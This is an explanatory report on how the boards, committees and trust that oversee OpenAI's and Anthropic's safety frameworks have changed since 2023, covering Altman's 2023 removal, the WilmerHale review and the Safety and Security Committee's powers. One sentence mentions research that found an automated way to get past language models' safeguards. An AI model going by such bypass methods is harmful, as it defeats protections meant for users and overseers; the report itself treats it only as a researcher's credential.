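# Changes in the boards and committees that oversee frontier AI safety policies

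## What are these bodies, and how can a change of members affect their scrutiny?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for, what safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from December 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Both companies revise their frameworks, and both name bodies that must approve a revision, advise on it or be told about it. At OpenAI these are the board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic they are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board. The membership of all these bodies has changed repeatedly since 2023. Whether the changes made the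 bodies better or worse at testing a proposed revision depends on what powers each body has and how much difference a single member can make.

### Safety frameworks

A framework pairs a capability with a response. For example, one threshold in the RSP covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters against dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

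Small changes of wording in a safety framework can matter a good deal, and a reviewer who skims will miss them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI, and two of the companies revised theirs during the work. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. By August xAI had dropped the promise and wrote only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version of its framework kept "substantially" but dropped the figure.

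The law provides only a limited check on changes to these policies. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate documents for these legal duties. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic still describes the RSP as voluntary. The companies' internal bodies are therefore the main check on a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework or the RSP.

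### Boards, committees, trusts and nonprofits

A board of directors is the small group of people with the final legal say over a company. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025, are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Ordinarily, the board hires and oversees the chief executive, and shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. The board acts by majority vote of the directors present, if enough attend to form a quorum.

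Some directors are also executives. An independent director is not an executive, although each company may define "independent" more strictly or more loosely. An observer may attend meetings but not vote. A director with a conflict of interest may stand aside from a decision, which is called recusal.

A board committee is a smaller group of directors that does part of the board's work. Delaware law lets a board give a committee all but a few of its powers, such as the power to change the company's bylaws. A board can also create a committee that only reads reports and gives advice. A committee's power therefore depends on what the board delegated to it.

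Both companies are also public benefit corporations, or PBCs. The PBC chapter of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires the directors of these for-profit companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The duty is easy to meet, because any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment could approve satisfies it. It is also hard to enforce, because members of the public cannot sue over it, and shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so the lower threshold now applies there.

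When Anthropic announced its trust, it gave this weakness as the reason for having one. PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. A trust can change who elects them. Trustees hold property and must use it for someone's benefit or, in the less common "purpose trust", for a stated purpose. If the property is a special class of shares with the right to elect directors, the trustees choose those directors without having money at stake. Delaware law allows such share classes, and only holders of the class can vote to remove, without cause, a director they elected. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's version as its outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its shares are called Class T stock. The trustees do not run the company, and as trustees they have no vote on its board.

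A controlling nonprofit holds a similar position through a different structure. A nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich, and its own board governs it. It controls a company when it can choose most of the company's directors. The closest thing to a statutory test is in the part of the Delaware Code on conflicts of interest, which treats a shareholder as controlling if it has a majority of the votes, a right to pick a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with real managerial authority. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, so OpenAI has two boards. The Safety and Security Committee is now a committee of the Foundation's board.

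### Five roles in a revision

A body can take part in a revision by proposing it, approving it, giving advice beforehand, receiving notice afterwards, or holding the power to remove the people who decide.

Suppose an invented company, Corvane, promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model before release. Its managers want to limit the promise to models "significantly more capable" than the last one. The chief executive and the safety officer propose the change and choose its wording and date, and nobody else sees the drafts they rejected. They must then consult a trust, whose five members object that nobody has defined "significantly". The chief executive must hear their objection but can proceed anyway. The board must approve the change. Its seven directors could refuse, which would leave the old promise in place, or they could insist on a definition before approving.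 They vote four to three in favour, without a definition. A fortnight later, when the new rule is already in force, the company notifies an advisory committee of scientists, who can ask difficult questions about it.

The trust also elects four of Corvane's seven directors, and it now replaces two who voted yes. This does not restore the old promise, because the new board would have to pass another revision to do so. The power to remove directors mostly influences them before they vote, because they know they may have to answer for their decision. That power also depends on the rules that govern the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October 2026 registration document as allowing the company's founders and employees, acting together, to overrule its trust.

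One body can hold several roles at once. Under the current RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The same two executives approve Risk Reports, Anthropic's periodic published assessments of the dangers of its models, and tell the board and the trust afterwards. But Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

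OpenAI's wording is harder to classify. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Managers also present material updates of the Frontier Governance Framework to the committee "for oversight". This falls short of approval, because the wording doesn't require the committee's consent before a change. It may still be more than notice, because OpenAI also says, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, that the board may reverse a decision of the company's leaders where necessary.

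### Five measures of scrutiny

Here, scrutiny means how far a body can test a proposal and how far it does. Banks have a comparable idea called "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is advisory and concerns the mathematical models that banks rely on. The consultancy iason summarises it as calling for independent, expert review with enough authority to influence changes. That gives three measures: formal power, independence and expertise. Timing and the use of formal power also matter, because an independent expert with a veto may provide little scrutiny if the draft arrives too late or the veto goes unused.

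| Measure | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Formal power | The verb in the governing document, such as "approve", "consult" or "present to" |
| Independence | Whether a member has a job, shares or business ties with the company |
| Expertise | A working record in a field the framework covers, such as biosecurity, computer security or machine learning |
| Access to information | A written right to a particular document before the decision |
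| Recorded use of power | A minute, changelog entry or public statement showing that the body asked for more, delayed, amended or refused |

The sign of independence is stricter than the legal test. Under the Delaware Code, directors are disinterested in a transaction if they are not a party to it and have no interest or relationship likely to impair their judgment about it. Being nominated by an interested person does not, by itself, count against a director. Owning the company's stock also does not, by itself, create a conflict when a director of a public benefit corporation balances profit against public benefit. A director could therefore pass the legal test and still own shares that gain value when the company releases a model sooner.

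A board's access to information is the measure outsiders find hardest to judge. The accountancy body ACCA warns that some boards never see everything the executives know, or see it too late to affect the decision. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers give them, so a board can lawfully act on little information. A written right to request more information helps, within limits. Anthropic's trustees may request whatever is reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but Morley and colleagues add that the company may withhold material to protect customer confidentiality, or where the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit.

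Much of the challenge that boards and committees pose to executives is never recorded. The consultancy EY observes that directors and executives often talk between meetings, and that these talks can change decisions but are rarely written down. Financial firms have begun to note in their minutes when a board asked for further analysis or postponed an approval. Delaware requires every corporation to have an officer who records the board's proceedings, but companies seldom publish minutes. The lack of a public record of challenge is therefore only weak evidence that a body approved something without scrutiny, though a single documented refusal is strong evidence that it can refuse.

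SaferAI's scores are based on written commitments and do not measure whether OpenAI's board committee or Anthropic's trust had ever turned down a proposal. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for board-level risk oversight because of its committee, and Anthropic 25 per cent because its board had no designated risk committee. For having a further oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75 per cent and OpenAI zero.

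### What a change of members can do

The clearest trade-off comes when an executive leaves an oversight body. The body becomes more independent, since no member is judging his or her own proposals, but it may become less well informed. The executive knew which recent test results looked odd and which team was pressing for an early release. The remaining members must find out by asking, which requires knowing what to ask. A right to regular briefings can make up much of the loss. Inviting the executive back as an observer would too, but would bring back some of the pressure that the departure removed.

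A vacancy leaves one fewer person to review the material, and it can also change the number of members needed for a quorum. Delaware's default quorum for a committee is a majority of the members then serving, so a committee of four needs three members present, but only two after one resignation. For a full board, the default is a majority of the total number of directors. On that wording, a seven-seat board still needs four directors present when one seat is empty.

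A vacant seat can also shift voting power. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board shortly before its stock-market listing. The board had seven seats, four of them for directors elected by the trust, and one of those four was vacant. With every seat full, the trust's directors could outvote the others by four to three. With the vacancy, the split was three to three, and the chief executive, one of the other three, could break a tie. The trust had therefore lost its potential majority without any rule change. Filling the seat would restore that majority and let the trustees add a skill the board lacked.

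A new specialist adds expertise to a body but doesn't change its powers. If a body has only a right to be consulted, it still has only that right after a biosecurity researcher joins. The indirect effect may be larger, because a specialist can tell which test is missing from a report and so learn more from the same access. Appointing a specialist can also make the body less independent, because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for or taken funding from the companies that build these models.

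A body's formal power tends to depend on its written rules rather than on who its members are. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the right to call for outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust would have gained these rights whoever its trustees were. New members change formal power mainly when they rewrite the rules, or when a board with different members delegates more or less to a committee.

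The effect on recorded use is the least predictable. A newcomer may insist on having objections in the minutes, or may defer to colleagues for a year while learning the job. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues say ensures that their peers reassess them often. Short terms make it easier to replace both passive trustees and troublesome ones. Frequent replacement also erodes institutional memory. A member who was present for the last revision knows what the company promised in exchange for each concession, but a successor who has only the published text may not notice when one of those promises disappears.

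## Who replaced the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI had six directors on 17 November 2023. Three were executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who heads the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That day, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out. By 29 November, Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

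### The removal and the return

In its announcement that day, the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The four directors also removed Brockman from the board and as its chair, though they wanted him to stay on as an employee. Brockman had not known of their plans, Fortune (2024) reported, and he resigned.

Much of the detail about the months before Altman's removal comes from sworn testimony. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever told the court that he had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year, according to the radio station 97.9 WEVE. At the board's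 request, he had gathered his evidence in a 52-page document, which he sent only to the independent directors. In it he described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting executives against one another, Fortune (2026) reported. Toner testified that the board's decision began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns. She said no single incident caused it and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

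Altman's removal lasted four days. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and bring him back, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired him and Brockman, as Good Morning America reported. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's first choice to replace Altman, ran the company for two days and pressed for his return. The board's second choice, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

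On 29 November OpenAI presented what Altman called a "new initial board" of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at this point. Microsoft gained an observer, a position it gave up in July 2024. Taylor promised a larger board with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy". OpenAI added no directors for more than three months, so these three were the whole board when it issued its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

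### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of the events, and in December they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. They finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but kept the report itself private, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

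According to the summary OpenAI released, the directors removed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. WilmerHale judged that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement accurately described its reasons. Taylor added that the old directors had acted in good faith, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported in *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

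The lawyers were more critical of how the directors removed Altman. They found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to its concerns. The board had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

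The old board had referred in its announcement to a "deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with a finding that it made no full inquiry. Sutskever's testimony suggests both descriptions could be partly right. He had considered removing Altman for a year and set out his case at length in writing, but only a handful of people took part in the discussion, and Altman was not included.

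Outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. The committee was also in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers, who had to advise the board on whether to endorse Altman's return, owed their seats to the settlement that restored him. The findings may still be right, and WilmerHale had its own reputation to protect. But the summary doesn't settle whether Altman had in fact misled his directors, which is the most important point for oversight. It establishes only that they removed him because they believed he had.

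### What the former directors knew about safety

Toner took up that point publicly in May 2024, saying on The TED AI Show podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. As a result, she said, directors had almost no way to tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. That month, she and McCauley also argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

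Taylor said in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed to see Toner return to the subject. He cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's removal, and noted that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman back. He and Summers then wrote their own article for The Economist, rejecting the former directors' account and describing Altman as forthcoming with the new board.

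The reply addresses a different issue from the complaint, because a director can believe that every product on sale is safe and still be unable to rely on what the chief executive tells her about how the company tests them. WilmerHale's finding rules out a dispute over a dangerous product. It doesn't address Toner's claim that the board lacked accurate information, and may be consistent with it, since the firm accepted that a lack of candour was the board's reason. The new directors' good experience of Altman is relevant, but only as evidence of how he treated them.

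In 2026 Toner and McCauley repeated parts of their account under oath. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to directors not hearing about things, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley also said that Altman had not told the board of the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said he had also failed to disclose possible conflicts of interest. After Toner published a paper containing some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, McCauley said, Altman misled another director into thinking that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

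McCauley admitted in her deposition, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered, that by 2023 she and others doubted whether the nonprofit's old board was exercising meaningful oversight of the business at all. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had joined in 2018, cautiously optimistic that the board's structure could resist investors, though it depended on managers keeping the directors informed.

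Murati gave the most specific example of a safety process going wrong. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board, made up of staff rather than directors, that reviewed new models before release. She testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel. Altman made the statement to an executive, not to the directors, and Murati described her criticism of him as entirely about management. But it bears on Toner's claim, because if the chief technology officer had to ask a lawyer whether a review was required, part-time directors would have had little chance of finding out for themselves.

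Directors in 2023 would have needed someone willing to give them accurate test results and someone able to judge what those results showed about safety. Lopatto, who followed the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's remark that making AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, with no settled way to test for safety. Toner thought the deployment safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

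All these witnesses had left OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute they were describing. Musk's side also had an interest in drawing out the most damaging testimony. But two directors gave matching accounts of the ChatGPT launch under oath, and Sutskever, who had since come to regret his part in the removal, supported what they said about Altman's candour.

### Every change to the board since

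Altman returned to the board on 8 March 2024, the day the review ended, and three other directors joined. The next three directors joined one at a time: Paul Nakasone (Peters, *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*), Zico Kolter (OpenAI, 2024) and Adebayo Ogunlesi (Newsio, *OpenAI adds BlackRock exec Adebayo Ogunlesi to board of directors*, 2025). The OpenAI Foundation then announced two bankers, who joined in July 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). The table covers the nonprofit's board, which has shared most of its members with the company's board since October 2025.

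| Date | Change | Background | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman leave | Chief executive; president and board chair | Altman "not consistently candid"; Brockman's exit described only as part of the transition |
| 29 November 2023 | Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever leave | AI policy researcher; entrepreneur; chief scientist | Settlement that restored Altman |
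| 29 November 2023 | Bret Taylor (chair) and Larry Summers join | Former co-head of Salesforce; former Treasury secretary | To build a full board and oversee a review |
| 8 March 2024 | Sam Altman returns | Chief executive | Board's confidence in him after the review |
| 8 March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann joins | Former head of the Gates Foundation; Pfizer director | Experience of leading global organisations and dealing with regulators |
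| 8 March 2024 | Nicole Seligman joins | Former general counsel of Sony | As for Desmond-Hellmann |
| 8 March 2024 | Fidji Simo joins | Head of the grocery delivery company Instacart | As for Desmond-Hellmann |
| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Expertise in cybersecurity |
| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Expertise in AI safety and alignment |
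| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Senior managing director at the investment firm BlackRock | Experience in finance and infrastructure |
| 2025 | Fidji Simo leaves | Director since March 2024 | Move into OpenAI's management |
| November 2025 | Larry Summers leaves | Director since November 2023 | Withdrawal from public commitments |
| July 2026 | David Vélez joins | Founder and head of the digital bank Nubank | Experience of leading global institutions through change |
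| July 2026 | Robin Vince joins | Head of the bank BNY; former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs | As for Vélez |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | AI alignment researcher; adviser at the US government's AI testing centre | Technical judgement and readiness to challenge assumptions |

Neither of the two later departures is known to have resulted from a dispute over safety. Simo left the board to run OpenAI's applications business, and keeping her seat would have given management a second vote. She gave up the executive job in July 2026 to recover from a chronic illness, according to *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026), and did not return to the board. Summers, one of the two directors who had overseen the WilmerHale review, resigned after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists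 eight directors, and neither Simo nor Summers is among them. Vélez, Vince and Christiano brought the total to eleven, and the membership had not changed again by December 2026.

### The new board against the old

On paper, OpenAI's case looks strongest on independence. Managers held half the board seats in November 2023, and the outsiders could not have formed a majority without Sutskever. As of December 2026, Altman is the only manager among the eleven directors, and OpenAI classes the other ten as independent. The company also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024.

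The improvement is harder to measure by the stricter sign of independence, which counts business ties as well as jobs. Inside Philanthropy notes that Taylor runs Sierra, an AI start-up. Ogunlesi's firm invests in infrastructure, which AI companies need in enormous quantities, and Kolter advises Gray Swan, an AI security company. The old board had ties of this kind too, since D'Angelo was running Quora at the time. None of these ties shows that a director has gone easy on management, but each gives a director a reason to care how well OpenAI's business or the wider industry does.

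Critics also object to how the new directors were chosen. Sitting directors choose their colleagues, and the three who chose the first newcomers held office under a deal that Altman's supporters had forced on the old board. But the old directors, though weak by then, had some say in who succeeded them. Altman publicly thanked Toner and McCauley for helping to reach the deal, and D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, was one of the three directors who chose the newcomers.

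For more than eight months after the old directors left, nobody on OpenAI's board had a record of work in AI safety. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on preparing OpenAI for more advanced AI, told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She was not a partisan of the old board, having signed the letter asking for Altman's return because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. The March 2024 appointments support her concern. All three appointees had run large organisations, experience that could have helped the old board in November 2023, but none had a record of work in AI safety, despite Taylor's promise.

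That changed when Kolter joined the board in August 2024. He had developed early methods for building deep-learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning that small changes to an input provably cannot alter the output. In 2023 his team found an automated way to get past the safeguards of language models. The old board's only comparable technical expert was Sutskever, who reported to the chief executive he was supposed to oversee. Toner knew AI policy well, but she was not an engineer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models from human feedback. With him and Kolter, the board now has two non-executive specialists who can interpret a safety evaluation for themselves. Campbell's criticism was fair to the board of early 2024 but no longer applies, though nine of the eleven directors are still not specialists in the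 field.

The old board most clearly showed its willingness to confront management, because it dismissed the chief executive. But it handled the dismissal so badly that it lost the dispute within days. OpenAI's defenders can reasonably argue that directors who prepare carefully, listen to the other side and keep the staff's support will change more than directors who surprise everyone. Some of the March 2024 reforms would have helped the old board. It had depended on one senior insider coming forward in private, whereas employees and contractors now have an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline's value depends on whether serious reports reach the independent directors, which OpenAI's announcement did not specify.

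The full board has had no public confrontation with Altman since. That alone is weak evidence that the board is compliant, but the directors' incentives have shifted. Removing him now takes six votes if all eleven directors vote, and each director knows that three of the four who voted to remove him in 2023 were off the board within two weeks.

Two large transactions allow a rough comparison of the boards: Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, under the old board, and the restructuring of 2025, under the new one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, thought that in both cases the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return, The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth some $200 billion. OpenAI says the directors took independent financial advice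 in 2025 and approved the terms unanimously. If Schizer is right, the new board was no tougher a negotiator than the old one, despite having far more experience of finance. His view rested on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, so it counts for less than testimony from people who witnessed the decisions.

Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the board wants more dissent. He has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Jordan News, *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, 2026). When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it argued that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". When OpenAI introduced the three directors of March 2024, it praised their experience in leadership and regulation and did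 not mention dissent.

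## Why did Sam Altman leave OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and what did that change?

Sam Altman left the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, after the committee, with Altman still a member, recommended independent oversight of safety and security. OpenAI gave no other reason. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named the four directors who would sit on the new committee but did not mention that Altman had been on the old one. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave the committee new powers, which changed some things that Altman's exit did not.

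### The committee of May 2024

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's long-term safety work (Axios, *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model*, 2024). Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee (OpenAI, 2024). Five employees joined them: chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight).

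OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce and John Carlin, two former cybersecurity officials.

The committee could only make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was to evaluate and improve OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days. The board would then review its recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted. Meanwhile, the company had begun training its next major model.

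Critics immediately objected to the number of insiders. John Bambenek, who runs a consultancy, wrote in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) that the members seemed to be "entirely OpenAI employees or executives". He feared an echo chamber that would miss the risks of more advanced models. But three of the nine members, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, did not work for OpenAI, so the headline of IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) was more accurate. Some reports also exaggerated Altman's role. Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would lead the group, but Taylor chaired it.

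The staff members' seats also created a conflict of interest. Under the first Preparedness Framework, Madry's team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Weng, Schulman and Knight ran other parts of the company's safety and security work, so four of the five employees were helping to evaluate processes they managed. They probably knew the weak points better than any outside director could. But an employee who thought a launch date left too little time for testing would have had to say so to a committee that included the chief executive.

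The committee's membership changed three times during the review. Paul Nakasone joined in June, when he became a director. Schulman left OpenAI in early August, Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter joined on 8 August, with only 18 of the review's 90 days left. If nobody replaced Schulman, employees then held five of ten seats. By the time Altman left, the committee had already become somewhat more independent and gained a machine-learning expert from outside the company.

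### Outside pressure

Five senators wrote to Altman in the summer of 2024 with concerns that included the integrity of OpenAI's "governance structure and safety testing". They asked for answers by 13 August, according to the letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company applied rigorous safety protocols at every stage and that employees had ways to raise concerns, NDTV reported. The Decoder observed that OpenAI also pointed to its new committee in public statements, possibly because of the letter.

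On the day Kolter joined, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) reported that senators and former employees had criticized Altman's seat on the committee. Some former staff thought he did not take the risks of AI seriously enough and that his presence weakened the committee. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were being "increasingly marginalized" at the company.

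Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted Altman's exit as an attempt to answer concerns about conflicts of interest. The timing and the committee's call for independent governance fit that interpretation. A chief executive has an obvious conflict when he sits on a committee that must decide whether to hold back one of his company's products.

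That explanation also covers the employees, who left the committee with him. It doesn't explain why Taylor left, since he was not a manager, and the company gave no reason. As a result of his departure, the chair of the full board no longer also chaired the committee that reported to it.

### The recommendations of September 2024

OpenAI published the committee's recommendations on 16 September, 111 days after the board had created it. They covered five areas, and the company said it was adopting them:

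- **Governance:** make the committee an independent body of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members.
- **Security:** divide sensitive information more tightly within the company, hire more staff for round-the-clock security work, and consider a centre through which AI companies could share information about threats.
- **Transparency:** look for more ways to explain OpenAI's safety work to the public.
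- **Outside collaboration:** seek more independent tests of models and work with governments on safety standards.
- **A unified framework:** combine existing launch procedures into one safety and security framework, with clear criteria for releasing a model.

Several of these recommendations continued existing work. Under transparency, OpenAI cited its system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results and which it had long published. Under outside collaboration, it cited agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes that it had announced in August, before it published the recommendations. The governance changes departed more clearly from existing practice.

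The published list also shows little about how demanding the committee was. In May, OpenAI had promised an update only on recommendations the board adopted. If the board rejected a burdensome recommendation, the company had not committed to disclosing it.

OpenAI wrote that, under the fifth recommendation, the unified framework would be "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". Press coverage largely overlooked this power, which is stronger than oversight. OpenAI did not specify whether the framework would be a new version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document, or whether later changes would also need the committee's approval.

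### Who could delay a release?

OpenAI originally wrote that the committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including the authority to delay one. This left unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself, but most reports treated the power as the committee's own. Engadget, for example, wrote that the committee would have the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

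That sentence could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release, or that they have to act together. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for an AI summit in Paris, supports the first reading. In it, OpenAI wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", without mentioning the full board. Together, the two statements suggest that the committee could order a delay without first asking the board, and that the board could order one too.

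Neither statement makes clear whether the board could overrule the committee. A board can ordinarily take back powers it has delegated, so the committee probably had no absolute veto. In September 2024 OpenAI had nine directors, four of them on the committee. The other five were Altman, Taylor, Larry Summers, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Fidji Simo. If all nine had voted, those five could have overruled a delay by five votes to four. If Altman had stood aside because of his conflict of interest, the vote could have been tied at four to four, which would not have been enough to overrule the delay.

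Under the usual majority rule, a delay would also need support from three of the committee's four members if all of them voted, or from two if only three were present.

OpenAI said the committee could delay releases, but didn't mention a power to stop a model's training or its use inside the company. The Preparedness Framework then in force did restrict training. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower for risk with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. The committee could stop a launch that the company's leaders had accepted, but it is unclear whether it could halt a training run on its own authority.

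### The committee before and after

| Measure | May to September 2024 | From 16 September 2024 | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Made recommendations to the full board | Oversees launches, can delay a release and approves a unified safety framework | New powers |
| Independence | Six employees among nine members at the start, including the chief executive | No employees among four members | Exit of Altman and the staff |
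| Expertise | Heads of four safety and security teams and the chief scientist; later also Nakasone and Kolter | A machine-learning researcher, a cybersecurity specialist, a lawyer and a technology executive | Exit of the staff |
| Access to information | Members who ran much of the work under review | Briefings from management, regular technical reports and meetings with safety staff | Exit of the staff and new reporting arrangements |
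| Recorded use of power | Recommendations in five areas; a review of the o1 model | No delay mentioned when OpenAI described the power in February 2025 | Unclear |

Altman's exit mainly made the committee more independent. Without its new powers, the remaining directors would have been free to criticise management but could still only have advised the board. If Altman had stayed, he could have voted on whether to use those powers to delay his own company's product. His exit made it more plausible that members would use them against management's wishes.

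The committee lost more expertise when the employees left than when Altman did. It kept Kolter and Nakasone but lost every member who worked on OpenAI's models every day. None of the four remaining members specialized in biological or chemical weapons, although the Preparedness Framework covered both. Outside advisers could have filled that gap, but OpenAI did not name Joyce, Carlin or any other adviser in September.

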